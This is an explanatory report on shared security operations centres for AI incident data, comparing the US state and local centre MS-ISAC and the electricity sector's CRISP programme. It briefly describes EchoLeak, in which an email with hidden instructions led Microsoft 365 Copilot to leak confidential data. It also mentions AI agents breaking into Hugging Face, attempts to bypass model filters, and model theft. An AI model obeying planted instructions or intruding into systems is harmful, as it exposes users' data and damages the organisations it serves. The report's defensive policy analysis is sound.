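# Shared security operations centres for AI incident data: who may join, how members are monitored, and who holds and releases the data

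## What a shared security operations centre does, and what counts as AI incident data

A security operations centre (SOC) has staff who watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigate suspicious activity and help deal with it. A shared SOC does this for several independent organisations, usually in one sector, and warns all of them about what it finds at any one of them. US state and local governments, US electricity companies and operators of Danish infrastructure already have such arrangements. A newer question is whether a government-backed centre could do the same for AI companies and the organisations that depend on their models.

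There is some demand for a shared security operations centre. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security. Information and incident sharing came second, behind a national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell security services to AI developers.

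### The work, step by step

Suppose an employee's account at an AI company starts copying large files at three in the morning from a server that holds a model. A SOC can notice this only if it already collects telemetry, the records that monitored systems send out, such as network traffic, access logs or the recorded actions of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software). A sensor is a device or program on the organisation's network that collects telemetry and raises alerts. A SOC has to choose which telemetry to collect. According to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US non-profit research company, data from individual machines generally shows more about an intrusion than network traffic does, and too much data overwhelms the analysts.

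The next step is detection, in which software compares the records with known signs of attack and with the system's usual behaviour, reducing the data to an amount people can read. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable, such as a login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or violates law or security policy. The copying at 3 a.m. is so far only an event that software has flagged.

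An analyst then triages it, checking whether the alert is real and judging how severe and urgent it is. NIST advises against handling cases in order of arrival. If a phone call shows that a scheduled backup caused the alert, the centre closes it. Otherwise, it investigates what happened in what order, which machines were affected, what the root cause was, and whether the same traces appear elsewhere. Teams that skip that last search can leave an intruder active on other machines. The centre warns the people who need to act and helps them respond, perhaps by disabling the account or isolating the server. However, a team that shuts an intruder out immediately loses the chance to learn what they were after by watching them.

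### One centre, many members

A centre that serves many organisations can compare events across them. An odd login at one company is probably noise, but if it also appears at four others within a week, it looks like a campaign, a coordinated series of attacks. NIST notes that a provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any one customer would alone, because it can correlate events across its customers, and may then use one customer's incident to protect the others.

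Authority is harder to establish for a shared centre. An ordinary SOC, as MITRE describes it, gets its powers and budget from the organisation it belongs to, under a charter that executives sign. A shared centre belongs to no single member, so it can read a log or cut off a server only if a contract or statute allows it. NIST says such contracts should settle beforehand whether the provider may pass sanitised incident details to other customers and whether it may shut down services by itself. Members will probably keep the power to shut down their own services. The centre's analysts will also know each network less well than in-house staff do, so they will more often have to ask the member about activity such as a backup.

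The centre itself also creates a risk, because a provider with privileged access to many networks can have a malicious insider or be breached itself. Gekker and colleagues therefore want any AI sharing system to be protected as a high-value asset. A centre with sensors at every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

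People easily confuse a shared SOC with four other things:

- An ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center) is a US-style membership body through which a sector exchanges security information; some ISACs run a shared SOC and some do not.
- An incident response team contains and repairs the damage once someone has found an incident, and may consist of staff, contractors or specialists on call.
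- A clearinghouse receives, checks, sorts and forwards reports without monitoring the reporters' systems.
- A public incident database, such as the AI Incident Database, collects accounts of harm for anyone to read, largely from news articles.

Clearinghouses, databases and ISACs without a SOC receive only what somebody decides to report or publish. A centre with its own sensors can also collect data that nobody has chosen to share. This is its main attraction, and also a good reason for a company to think carefully before giving it access.

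In an early proposal for AI, *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggested that frontier developers each use an in-house SOC to respond to incidents after a model's release. By "deployment corrections" they meant restrictions on a model already in use, from blocking particular users or capping hourly output to withdrawing the model altogether. In one of their scenarios, a company's SOC detects a surge of attempts to bypass a model's filters and alerts the head of security, and the company withdraws the model. They offered the SOC as a template and acknowledged that a trust-and-safety team might do much of the job instead. They also expanded the SOC's role beyond detecting network intruders to include tracking ways to bypass a model's safeguards, campaigns of misuse, and signs of dangerous behaviour by the model itself.

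### The data and why companies guard it

A security centre needs a broad definition of an AI incident, one that covers attacks on AI systems or their developers as well as events in which an AI system causes or helps cause harm or unauthorised access. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a narrower definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which covers harms that follow from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Model theft fits that definition badly, because it can happen without an AI system doing anything.

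Every SOC relies on network and access logs. They record which machine connected to which, who logged in, when and from where. A single line can reveal sensitive information. Logs in bulk reveal more, according to NIST's 2016 guide to sharing threat information, because a reader can infer who the users are, what state their devices are in and which security tools protect the network. Full captures of traffic may contain passwords. A company can mask the identifying parts, but it must do so consistently. If one address becomes A in the first file and Q in the second, an analyst cannot see that the same machine appears in both.

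Agent transcripts reveal far more. The activity log that Ezell and colleagues describe contains the developer's and user's instructions, the web pages and files the agent read, its reasoning trace (the text a model writes as it works through a task), its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software, such as a browser) and their results. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices describe what happened but omit the records that would show why the model complied. An investigator wants those records, but they may contain users' personal details, customers' business secrets and the design of the developer's defences. They are also imperfect evidence, because a reasoning trace does not always match the reasoning behind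 an action, and they may not have been kept. In 2025 the developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers terms under which they stored nothing by default.

Records of misuse, such as an account using a model to write malware, identify a paying customer who may be wrongly suspected. They also show which technique got past the safeguards, which could help other developers fix the same weakness in their own models but could also help criminals exploit it.

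Model theft can involve an intrusion to take the weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. It can also involve distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the original's answers to many questions; Gekker and colleagues count this as theft too. Intrusions leave traces in access logs, and distillation leaves them in patterns of queries. Anyone who sees either kind of evidence can learn how a company guards its main asset and how close it came to losing it. Competitors who pool such evidence may also worry about antitrust law. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that existing safe harbours (legal promises that sharing under stated conditions will not expose the sharer to specified liability) do not necessarily cover information about attacks such as data poisoning, the corruption of the material a model learns from. It recommends a new safe harbour to accompany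 the planned AI-ISAC, a US centre for AI security information.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. Aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents. At an AI company, a near miss may have no victim and no outside witness, so reporting it is a voluntary admission of weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries separately on whether they have a legal duty to report incidents, coverage of near misses, and formal arrangements to share the reports. That seems right, because a country can easily have the legal duty without the other two.

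*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, notes that developers and the firms that deploy their models have detailed but isolated records of their own systems' failures, while public databases are broad but lack detail. The paper is less convincing when it argues that much of this information should be less sensitive than cyber security data, and that anonymising it is a solvable engineering problem. That may be true for a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy, but a transcript that shows how to defeat a model's safeguards is more sensitive, and there are so few frontier developers that a description of how a model behaved may be enough to identify its maker. Anonymity also prevents recipients from confirming that two reports come from independent sources, as NIST's 2016 guide points out.

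### Who may pass the data on

The custodian is the body that stores shared data and is responsible for protecting it. Storing data does not by itself give the custodian the right to release it. Under originator control, whoever supplied a piece of data decides whether it may be shared further.

Security teams commonly express such limits with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that tell a recipient how far information may travel. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* is the standard text, from an international association of incident response teams. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* dates the US cyber agency's adoption of version 2.0, the current one, to 1 November 2022. It has four labels and one stricter variant:

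| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source, so the protocol is a form of originator control. However, an AMBER report to a shared centre could still reach a competitor that needs to know. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, which describes the centre's members exactly, and it allows an "organisation" to be as broad as the whole membership of a sharing body. A company that wants only the centre's analysts to see its report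 would need to state that restriction explicitly, which the protocol permits.

The labels are not law either. FIRST states that they are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public body that holds an AMBER file may still have to release it unless a statute exempts it. Originator control can also delay a warning while the centre waits for the supplier's permission. One remedy in NIST's 2016 guide is the tear line. The supplier puts the signs of attack in one part of the report and the sensitive account of how it found them in another, so that the centre can send out the first part alone.

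### What pooling buys

Let each of *n* members spot a given campaign with probability *p*. One member misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the members' chances are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the centre hears of it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* = 0.1, a company alone has a 10% chance of learning of the campaign. A centre with 6 members has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶), and one with 20 members has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The seventh member adds about 5 percentage points and the twenty-first only about 1. A centre that admitted only frontier developers would be at the low end of this range, which is an argument for also admitting cloud companies and large users of AI.

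The calculation depends on three assumptions, none of which will hold fully for real members. The first is that members detect campaigns independently. If they all rely on the same detection product and it misses the campaign, they all miss it; in the extreme case, the chance stays at 10% however many join. The second is that members share every detection. If they share half, the figures fall to about 26% and 64%. Company lawyers often restrict what members can share. Members that contribute nothing also still get the warnings, so Gekker and colleagues suggest fees and contribution rules to stop free-riding. The third is that the campaign targets every member. If it targets only 3 of 20, the chance is 27%, and if a theft is planned against one developer, pooling reports does not improve the chance of detecting it the first time.

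The formula fits an ISAC, whose members report what they have spotted, better than it fits a shared SOC. Sensors that send alerts straight to the centre largely remove the second problem. An analyst who sees faint traces at several members may also recognise a campaign that no member would have spotted alone. But false alarms also add up. If each of 20 members has a 1% chance of raising one on a given day, the centre gets at least one on about 18% of days.

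### Four questions for any arrangement

Existing and planned arrangements differ a good deal in their details. Four questions bring out most of what an AI company would want to know before it joined one:

1. **Who may join?** Wider membership raises the chance of hearing about an attack, and also the number of people who could leak what they learn.
2. **How does the centre monitor its members?** It may install sensors, take telemetry that members select, or rely on reports alone.
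3. **Who holds the data, and who may release it?** The custodian, the supplier and a government with disclosure laws may each have a claim.
4. **Who governs the centre, and who pays for it?** A funder that can withdraw its money can end the monitoring, whatever the members want.

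## The centre for US state and local governments (MS-ISAC): open membership and federally funded monitoring

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) passes security warnings to US state and local governments and runs a 24-hour security operations centre (SOC) for them. Membership was free for about two decades because the federal government paid much of the cost. Federal funding ended in 2025, and most members have since left.

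William Pelgrin, then New York State's chief security officer, launched MS-ISAC in 2003 with a small group of north-eastern states. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Since late 2010 MS-ISAC has been part of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit based near Albany, New York. It reached 10,000 members in 2020, as CIS announced in *MS-ISAC Has Reached 10,000 Members*, and had 18,574 on the day the last of its federal funding ended.

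### Who may join and what they sign

According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, membership is open to state agencies, local governments, public schools and universities, public utilities, public hospitals, and tribal and territorial governments, but not to private companies. Such a wide membership limits what the centre can safely send out. If three people at each of 18,574 member organisations read a members-only alert, it has more than 55,000 readers. That does little harm when the alert lists a ransomware gang's internet addresses, but it would be riskier if the alert described how to get past an AI model's safeguards.

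Members sign a short contract. MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026), the version for bodies whose state pays for their membership, lasts a year and renews automatically, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice. The member accepts a charter and a set of terms for exchanging information, both of which MS-ISAC may update. It also authorises MS-ISAC to give the member's data to the state, with the member's name attached, under terms specific to that state. The services come without any warranty, and neither side's liability can exceed the fees the member paid over the past twelve months. Read literally, this cap is zero for a body whose state paid. A county may find these terms acceptable for a cheap service, but a frontier developer would probably want far stronger protection before it let an outside centre near its model weights.

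Membership does not include network sensors, which MS-ISAC (2026) lists among the optional extras. Since October 2025, only members have been able to buy these extras.

| | Comes with membership | Costs members extra | Free to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Alerts, briefings and a weekly list of malicious addresses | Briefings written for one member | Advisories, typically within 72 hours of members; fuller analysis after about two weeks |
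| Monitoring | Notices about leaked passwords, known flaws and criminals who sell access to networks | Albert network sensors; monitoring of individual machines | None |
| Blocking | A filter that stops users reaching known malicious sites | A fuller version of the filter | None |
| Help with attacks | Incident response and forensics, as resources allow | A platform for analysing malicious code; staged attacks to test defences | None |

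A basic member can call analysts at any hour, but those analysts see little of what happens inside its network. Delaying the free warnings is a sensible compromise, since outsiders still learn of a threat and members have a reason to pay rather than free-ride.

### The Albert sensor, step by step

Albert is an intrusion detection system, which looks for signs of attack and raises an alert but cannot block anything. CIS started the programme in 2011 and expanded it after Russian attempts to hack state and local systems around the 2016 election, as an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Some Republicans in Washington state cast a wary eye* (2022), recounts. The Center for Internet Security's *Albert FAQ* describes how it works:

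1. The member chooses which parts of its network to cover and sets up its equipment to send the sensor a copy of the traffic there. Since the sensor handles only a copy, it cannot slow or alter the real traffic.
2. The sensor compares the copy with about 25,000 signatures, which are patterns of known threats, such as the address of a server that criminals use to control infected machines. CIS sends out signatures daily, some bought commercially and some written by its own staff.
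3. A match sends an alert to the SOC, where an analyst judges whether the threat is credible.
4. If it is, the SOC notifies the member, on average in under five minutes. The notice names the affected system and the problem, includes the related traffic and recommends a remedy, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Albert*.
5. The member decides what to do. The SOC has no means of reaching into the network through the sensor.

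This design would probably miss the theft imagined earlier, in which an employee's account copies files from a model server at three in the morning. No signature would match if the files went to an ordinary storage service that wasn't on any threat list.

Alongside its alerts, the sensor would still record NetFlow, a log of each connection's addresses and ports, bytes sent and received, start and end times, and duration. Investigators who checked the log could see an unusually large transfer. According to a notice on BidNet Direct, a procurement site, the sensor also records passive DNS, a log of the site names that the network's machines looked up. CIS keeps NetFlow for six months, according to its fact sheet *About the Albert Sensor* (2023), and searches it again when it learns of a new threat. If analysts identify a gang's server in June, they can find a county that contacted it in March.

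Members can also search their own records. The standard package includes 32 query credits a month, and a complex query can use eight. Each query covers seven days within the past 30, and members have to ask the SOC for anything older.

CIS has been less clear about what the sensor reads than about what it keeps. A spokesman said in 2022 that it monitors only metadata (data about the traffic) and cannot inspect content, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ahead of election, Lincoln and Ferry counties resist urging*. In the FAQ, however, CIS rules out inspection only for encrypted communications. Matching traffic against signatures presumably involves reading some unencrypted content, even if CIS stores only connection records and alerts. A prospective member should therefore ask what the sensor reads as well as what CIS stores.

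Access to the data has depended on who paid for the sensor. State and local governments bought roughly 80% of the sensors, and CIS shares alerts and NetFlow from these with federal agencies only if the host explicitly approves. CISA, the federal cyber security agency, funded the other 20% and could request their full data. In incident response cases, CIS told CISA the victim's name, the type of case and the case notes unless the victim objected. If the victim marked its case TLP:RED, CISA could receive only information that did not identify the victim. These rules date from the federal funding agreement that expired in September 2025, so there are presumably no longer any federally funded sensors. Access still depends partly on who pays, since a state that buys membership for its local governments now receives their data with names attached.

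Albert also works only on a member's own premises, not in cloud services, so an AI company that trains or serves models on rented machines would need a different system. Anyone who wanted to see an AI agent's instructions and tool calls would also need a different system, because connection records do not include them.

### What the counts measure

In 2022 CIS said it investigated more than 25,000 Albert alerts in an average month. With just over 900 sensors, that was about one alert per sensor per day. According to the 2023 fact sheet, the figure was more than 23,000 a month, and analysts eliminated 75% of false positives.

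Members can't judge how far to trust a notice from the 75% figure alone, because that also depends on how many alerts are false to begin with. If 20,000 of 23,000 alerts are false and analysts remove 75% of the false ones, members receive 5,000 false notices and 3,000 real ones. If only 8,000 are false, members receive 2,000 false notices and 15,000 real ones.

Notification times have a similar weakness. The five-minute average runs from the sensor's alert to the notice, and for ransomware the Center for Internet Security's *4 Reasons SLTTs use Network Monitoring Systems* gives six minutes from malicious activity. Both are fast, but the average excludes attacks that the sensor misses, and neither figure includes the time until someone at the county reads the notice and acts. CIS also says Albert detects virtually all known threats that have documented signatures, which is nearly circular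 because Albert looks for those signatures. A better test would measure what share of all known intrusions, however discovered, Albert had flagged first.

All Albert sensors receive the same daily signatures, so they tend to miss the same attacks. Pooling helps because once one victim's case has given CIS a new signature, every sensor can have it within about a day.

The number of members is also a poor guide to how many networks the centre can monitor. In June 2026 MS-ISAC had 5,618 members and nearly 1,100 sensors, so even if every sensor sat at a different member, four out of five members would have none. The centre's coverage is wider than the sensor count suggests, because it also collects telemetry from about 400,000 machines and thousands of users of its web filter.

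### Counties that refused the sensor

Lincoln County, in eastern Washington State, suffered a ransomware attack soon after it installed an Albert sensor in 2020. The sensor gave no warning, and the attack took months to resolve. The county's commissioners ended the sensor agreement 13 months after signing it. Neighbouring Ferry County voted unanimously to remove its sensor in February 2022, and Grant County had declined to install one. The state's other 36 counties had working sensors, according to GovTech, and CIS said in 2022 that no counties outside Washington had disconnected.

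Some of the opposition was partisan. A local Republican chair circulated a memo that tried to tie CIS to the political left, although the programme had grown considerably under President Trump. Other objections were ones any careful company would raise. In the Odessa Record's *Commissioners request Albert Sensor bill veto* (2024), Lincoln County commissioner Rob Coffman said the county could not control where its data went or who saw it. He said it also could not independently check that CIS analysed only metadata, and nobody could use the Freedom of Information Act to find out because CIS is a nonprofit. Grant County's IT director worried that the device could be a weak point, and Ferry commissioner Nathan Davis questioned whether one central point should have access to every county.

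CIS replied that Albert is not foolproof, because it recognises only known hostile addresses, and that its advice on sensor placement addresses the concern about weak points. Geoff Hale of CISA compared the device to a camera that checks number plates against a list but does not look inside the cars. Matt Blaze, a security expert at Georgetown University with no connection to CIS, said the attack on Lincoln County showed why local networks need such defences.

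Blaze's argument shows that the county needed some defence, but not that it needed CIS's sensor. Lincoln County hired a private firm, Carbon Black, to monitor its network instead. The county now pays for its own monitoring and no longer gets warnings from other members, but its commissioners chose the supplier. The county had the better case on verification. An assurance that the sensor reads only metadata does not answer the complaint that members must take CIS's word for it, whereas an outside audit of the sensor's software and settings would.

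An AI company would probably have the opposite complaint about freedom of information. Coffman wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the custodian's records, whereas a developer would fear that. A private custodian suits the developer better on this point, but someone else then has to check what the custodian does.

Washington State responded by making monitoring compulsory. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report SB 5843* (2024) describes a bill that requires every county to run an intrusion detection system on its voting network at all times. The bill does not name a product, but Coffman pointed out that the Secretary of State had approved only CIS as a supplier. Lincoln and Grant counties testified against the bill, arguing among other things that counties had to ask permission to change anything in the Albert system. The bill became law, and NewsTalk 870's *WA Office of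 Secretary of State to Fund Cybersecurity Membership* reported in 2025 that county auditors, who run elections, must contract exclusively with CIS for sensors. The law closes the gap in coverage, but it probably did not make the commissioners trust the device more, since Coffman had said that state pressure was part of what made him suspicious.

### The end of federal money

MS-ISAC had an operating budget of $27 million for fiscal 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled its funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response, training and help for new members. Smart Cities Dive put the loss at $8.3 million and StateScoop at about $8.5 million. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) puts it at $10 million, perhaps because that figure includes funding lost at the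 same time by a sister centre for election offices.

Federal funding for Albert sensors, the web filter and security advisories continued until 30 September 2025, when the agreement between CISA and CIS expired. CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money to continue the cancelled work. Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at CIS, told county officials that the alternative was to stop the services completely and restructure, which would have harmed many governments. Few sectors have an operator with enough reserves to do this.

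CIS introduced paid membership in June 2025. Fees for a single organisation rise in tiers with its annual operating budget. The lowest tier covers organisations with budgets under $25 million, which can apply for a free first year because of hardship. Albert costs extra, and members pay a set-up fee for each sensor plus a charge that depends on how heavily they use their internet connection.

A state can instead buy membership for every public body within its borders or for its own agencies alone. StateScoop reported that CIS would charge states according to their IT operating budgets. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reported that, according to Mississippi's chief information security officer, Jay White, the new fees arrived after the state had set its budget. At first, states could not use the main federal grant for state and local cyber security to pay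 the fees. They now can, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

StateTech counted eleven statewide memberships at the start of February 2026. Later that month, Route Fifty listed sixteen states and territories, some of them still completing the purchase, and eight more states that had paid only for their own agencies. *Vermont Becomes the 13th State to Purchase MS-ISAC Membership* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), is dated late July, while the National Association of Counties counted sixteen states in November. The counts probably differ over territories and unfinished deals. By any of these counts, take-up slowed after the first winter. The states that have bought in have 38% of the US population, according to CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*.

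### Who left and who stayed

By mid-June 2026 membership had fallen about 70%, from 18,574 to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually and 2,895 that belonged through a statewide membership. John Gilligan, the head of CIS, called keeping almost half the states a "huge success" given how little notice they had. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee (2026) presented the passing of 5,000 members as evidence of steady growth. That is true of the paid scheme, which started with no members, but not of MS-ISAC as a whole, which had more than 18,000 members in September 2025.

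Nobody has published a breakdown of the departing members by size, so it is unclear whether small ones were more likely to leave than large ones. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties told Cybersecurity Dive that the fees were a problem for counties of every size, because larger ones also have more to pay for. At least 1,592 bodies with budgets below $25 million were members in June, though only 254 of them had free or discounted memberships. Kentucky left because it judged membership poor value for money. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its technology agency said that leaving deprived nearly 500 local bodies of a shared view of threats.

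A small town's membership therefore depends heavily on its state government. In June, more than half of the local members belonged through memberships paid for by fifteen states, any of which could cancel in a bad budget year. Connecticut had found the money but was unsure it could keep paying. Other state offices sometimes pay instead. Cascade PBS's *WA counties to join multistate election cybersecurity group* (2025) reported that Washington's Secretary of State had announced that year that the office would buy memberships for the counties. NewsTalk 870 reported that CIS's sister centre for election offices had designated 15 of the state's 39 counties as "cyber-underserved". Where a state has paid, a local body still has to sign up. GovTech reported that Kansas was encouraging public bodies outside MS-ISAC to name a contact and start using the services.

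Thousands of other organisations neither paid nor cancelled. In February Kizzee said CIS could not simply drop them and described a free scheme, MS-ISAC Connect, that would allow them to attend events and see the centre's data. By June CIS had begun removing them, starting with those that made little use of the services.

The centre's three main sources of telemetry shrank only slightly when members left, and Gilligan said its threat information was as good as before. CIS has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Governments had already been paying for most of the sensors, so the organisations that left were probably mostly ones that received warnings and sent little telemetry. Charging has therefore done more harm to their protection than to the centre's ability to detect attacks. An AI centre that relied on fees could expect the same. A frontier developer could easily afford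 the fee, but a school district that uses an AI tutor might leave because of it and stop receiving warnings about the tutor.

CIS has cut MS-ISAC's staff and automated more of its work, including onboarding new members. In September 2026, CIS also launched a pilot with OpenAI to strengthen state and local governments' cyber defences (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026). CIS still subsidises MS-ISAC, and Gilligan would not say for how long it will do so.

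Members have gained some formal say in how MS-ISAC is run now that they pay for membership. MS-ISAC already had an executive committee, which CIS consults about material changes to benefits. In the first half of 2026, it added an interim governance board of members to help set policies and priorities. Federal funding could still return under legislation proposed by Senator Mark Warner, described in GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). CIS has said that if the funding returned, it would work out new prices with the executive committee.

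## The US electricity sector's monitoring programme (CRISP): data held between companies, a regulator and a national laboratory

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) collects network data from US energy companies and compares it with government intelligence, including classified intelligence that most of the companies' staff cannot see. The US Department of Energy (DOE) developed CRISP, and the department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory analyses the data. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) manages the programme. E-ISAC is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit regulator that sets and enforces security rules for the power grid.

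A utility that joins therefore sends its data to a government laboratory through a programme housed at its own regulator. Participating utilities serve more than 90% of US electricity customers, according to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), given to a congressional committee by E-ISAC's chief executive. An older DOE page, *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*, put the share at just over 75%.

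### From a utility's network to the laboratory and back

Suppose a computer in a utility's billing office connects to an unfamiliar internet address. An information sharing device, which the utility has installed at the boundary of its business network, records the connection and sends the record to the laboratory, where software and analysts look for unusual patterns. E-ISAC's analysts also search CRISP data for threats. At this point the record is unclassified and still identifies the utility, which keeps ownership of its data, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026).

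A private security company could do all of this, but it could not check the address against classified information. DOE can, because it belongs to the US intelligence community. An intelligence agency might know from an intercepted message, for example, that a foreign military unit rents that address. The utility's record goes to people who are cleared to see this information, so the information does not have to be sent to the utility.

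If the address matches, the analysts have to warn the utility without exposing the source. They can send an unclassified alert that gives the address, the traffic to look for and advice on what to do, but not how the government knows. This resembles the tear line in NIST's guide, except that the government decides what can be shared. Under US classification rules, that decision generally belongs to the agency that classified the information, so neither the utility nor E-ISAC can make it.

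E-ISAC then removes anything that identifies the utility and posts the indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile address) on its portal. More than 1,900 member and partner organisations can use the portal, including companies without a CRISP device.

| Stage | Who holds the data | In what form | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The utility | Network records that identify it | The utility |
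| Analysis | The laboratory and E-ISAC's analysts | The same records | The utility, whose consent E-ISAC needs before disclosing attributable data |
| Comparison | Cleared analysts | The utility's records alongside classified intelligence | The classifying agency, for the intelligence |
| Alert | The utility and CRISP's analysts | An unclassified warning | E-ISAC, once it has removed the utility's identity |
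| Wider warning | E-ISAC's members and partners | Indicators without the utility's name | Recipients, as far as the TLP label allows |

A utility probably has less control over its data than ownership implies. CRISP also passes information to DOE, and a utility can hardly withdraw a finding that officials have already read. E-ISAC's guide gives no deadline for the laboratory to delete records. A company considering joining should ask how long DOE may keep its data and which other agencies may see it.

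It is also unclear how much classified information comes back to the companies. Ball told Congress that participants receive both classified and unclassified information, but DOE officials told the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, that they had shared no classified threat information with private companies from 2019 to 2022. The inspector general's 2022 report, *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, found that DOE had authorised no security clearances for this purpose in 2019 and 2020. The 2023 report of the same name listed 32 active clearances for company representatives in 2021 and 67 in 2022. Classified sharing may have begun since then. Companies and officials now also meet in classified settings at DOE's Energy Threat Analysis Center, a pilot scheme that E-ISAC belongs to. Even so, cleared executives can't pass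 classified information on to uncleared colleagues, who may include the staff running the company's firewall.

A related complaint, which officials made in the 2022 report, is that slow declassification could delay the sharing of threat information between federal bodies. The inspector general found no actual effect on sharing, and by the 2023 report the problem had greatly improved.

CRISP's method would suit some AI incidents better than others. If a foreign intelligence service tried to copy a developer's model weights, the connection might run through an address the government already knew, and connection records would be enough to reveal it. Misuse of a model is harder to check this way because the evidence is in the transcripts. A developer would have to let people with intelligence ties read what its users wrote, and its customers abroad would probably object.

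### What a device at the boundary misses

CRISP's devices monitor business networks but not operational technology (OT), the separate systems that control power lines and generators. The Department of Energy's *Essence™ Integration Pilot (EIP)* (2023) describes the department's attempt to combine the two kinds of data in a pilot with nine utilities. The pilot combined CRISP with Essence, a sensor for OT networks from the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association.

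Analysts first searched the OT data for any communication with systems outside the OT network. They then looked for the same communication in CRISP's data and judged whether it was legitimate. It probably was if an engineer had connected from the utility's own offices to update a setting, but probably not if someone had connected from outside the organisation.

The pilot showed that CRISP could take in data from another organisation's sensors, but it ran into several practical problems. The two devices' clocks had to agree before analysts could match their records. The volume of OT data overloaded equipment at the largest sites. NERC's security standards slowed the work because utilities had to document and justify every connection across the protected boundary. The project team had not allowed enough time for this.

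DOE's remedy for the volume of data was to filter and analyse it close to the sensor and send on much less. An AI centre might want to do the same even if it had plenty of storage, because most of the text from a developer's users would then never leave the company. The developer could search its agents' transcripts on its own machines and send the centre only the suspicious passages. But the centre would have to trust the developer's filter, and could not search the discarded text when it learned of a new threat.

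### Fees, subsidies and small utilities

CRISP is open to companies that own or operate electricity, oil or natural gas infrastructure and to organisations that support them. Participants pay a fee, but E-ISAC's 2026 guide does not state the amount. *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* (Vasquez, 2021) reports a complaint from Patrick Miller, a consultant and former NERC auditor, that the technology had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars around the end of 2020 and that E-ISAC had pushed utilities hard to buy it. Manny Cancel, then head of E-ISAC, replied that CRISP was relatively cheap for a defensive technology and that E-ISAC was looking for ways to lower the price further.

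The figure of 90% of customers is a poor guide to how many utilities take part. The US has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, most of them small, and relatively few large companies serve most of the population. In an older E&E News report, *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, former homeland security official Mark Weatherford predicted that small utilities would stay out until CRISP became "either affordable or subsidized".

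Since 2018, DOE has subsidised the participation of some utilities with fewer customers, mostly co-operatives and municipal companies, through a scheme called CRISP +30. Its funding has been about $3 million a year, which would pay for 15 utilities if each place cost $200,000. The Essence pilot brought in five more participants from a group that CRISP had mostly lacked. Ball asked Congress to keep funding CRISP +30, partly because some small utilities supply remote sites that matter to national defence.

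Utilities outside CRISP can still read its indicators on E-ISAC's portal. This helps, but a small utility that learns of a hostile address has to search its own records for it, and it may have neither the records nor anyone to search them. Small AI companies would be in a similar position if a centre sent them warnings without monitoring their systems.

E-ISAC's other work depends heavily on NERC, which raises most of its money through assessments that electricity consumers ultimately pay. These assessments will rise from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million by 2029, according to the American Public Power Association (2026) and two other groups representing publicly owned utilities. The figures cover all of NERC's work, not only E-ISAC. The groups asked NERC to check whether its spending on threat intelligence duplicates that of federal agencies. Even so, a levy on a whole industry is a steadier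 source of income than the federal agreement that MS-ISAC lost in 2025.

### A sharing centre inside a regulator

E-ISAC is part of NERC, which also punishes utilities for violating its compulsory standards. These standards cover matters such as who can log in to important systems and how quickly a utility fixes known flaws, and violations can lead to fines of millions of dollars. The drawback is that a utility that tells E-ISAC how an intruder got in may be describing its own violation.

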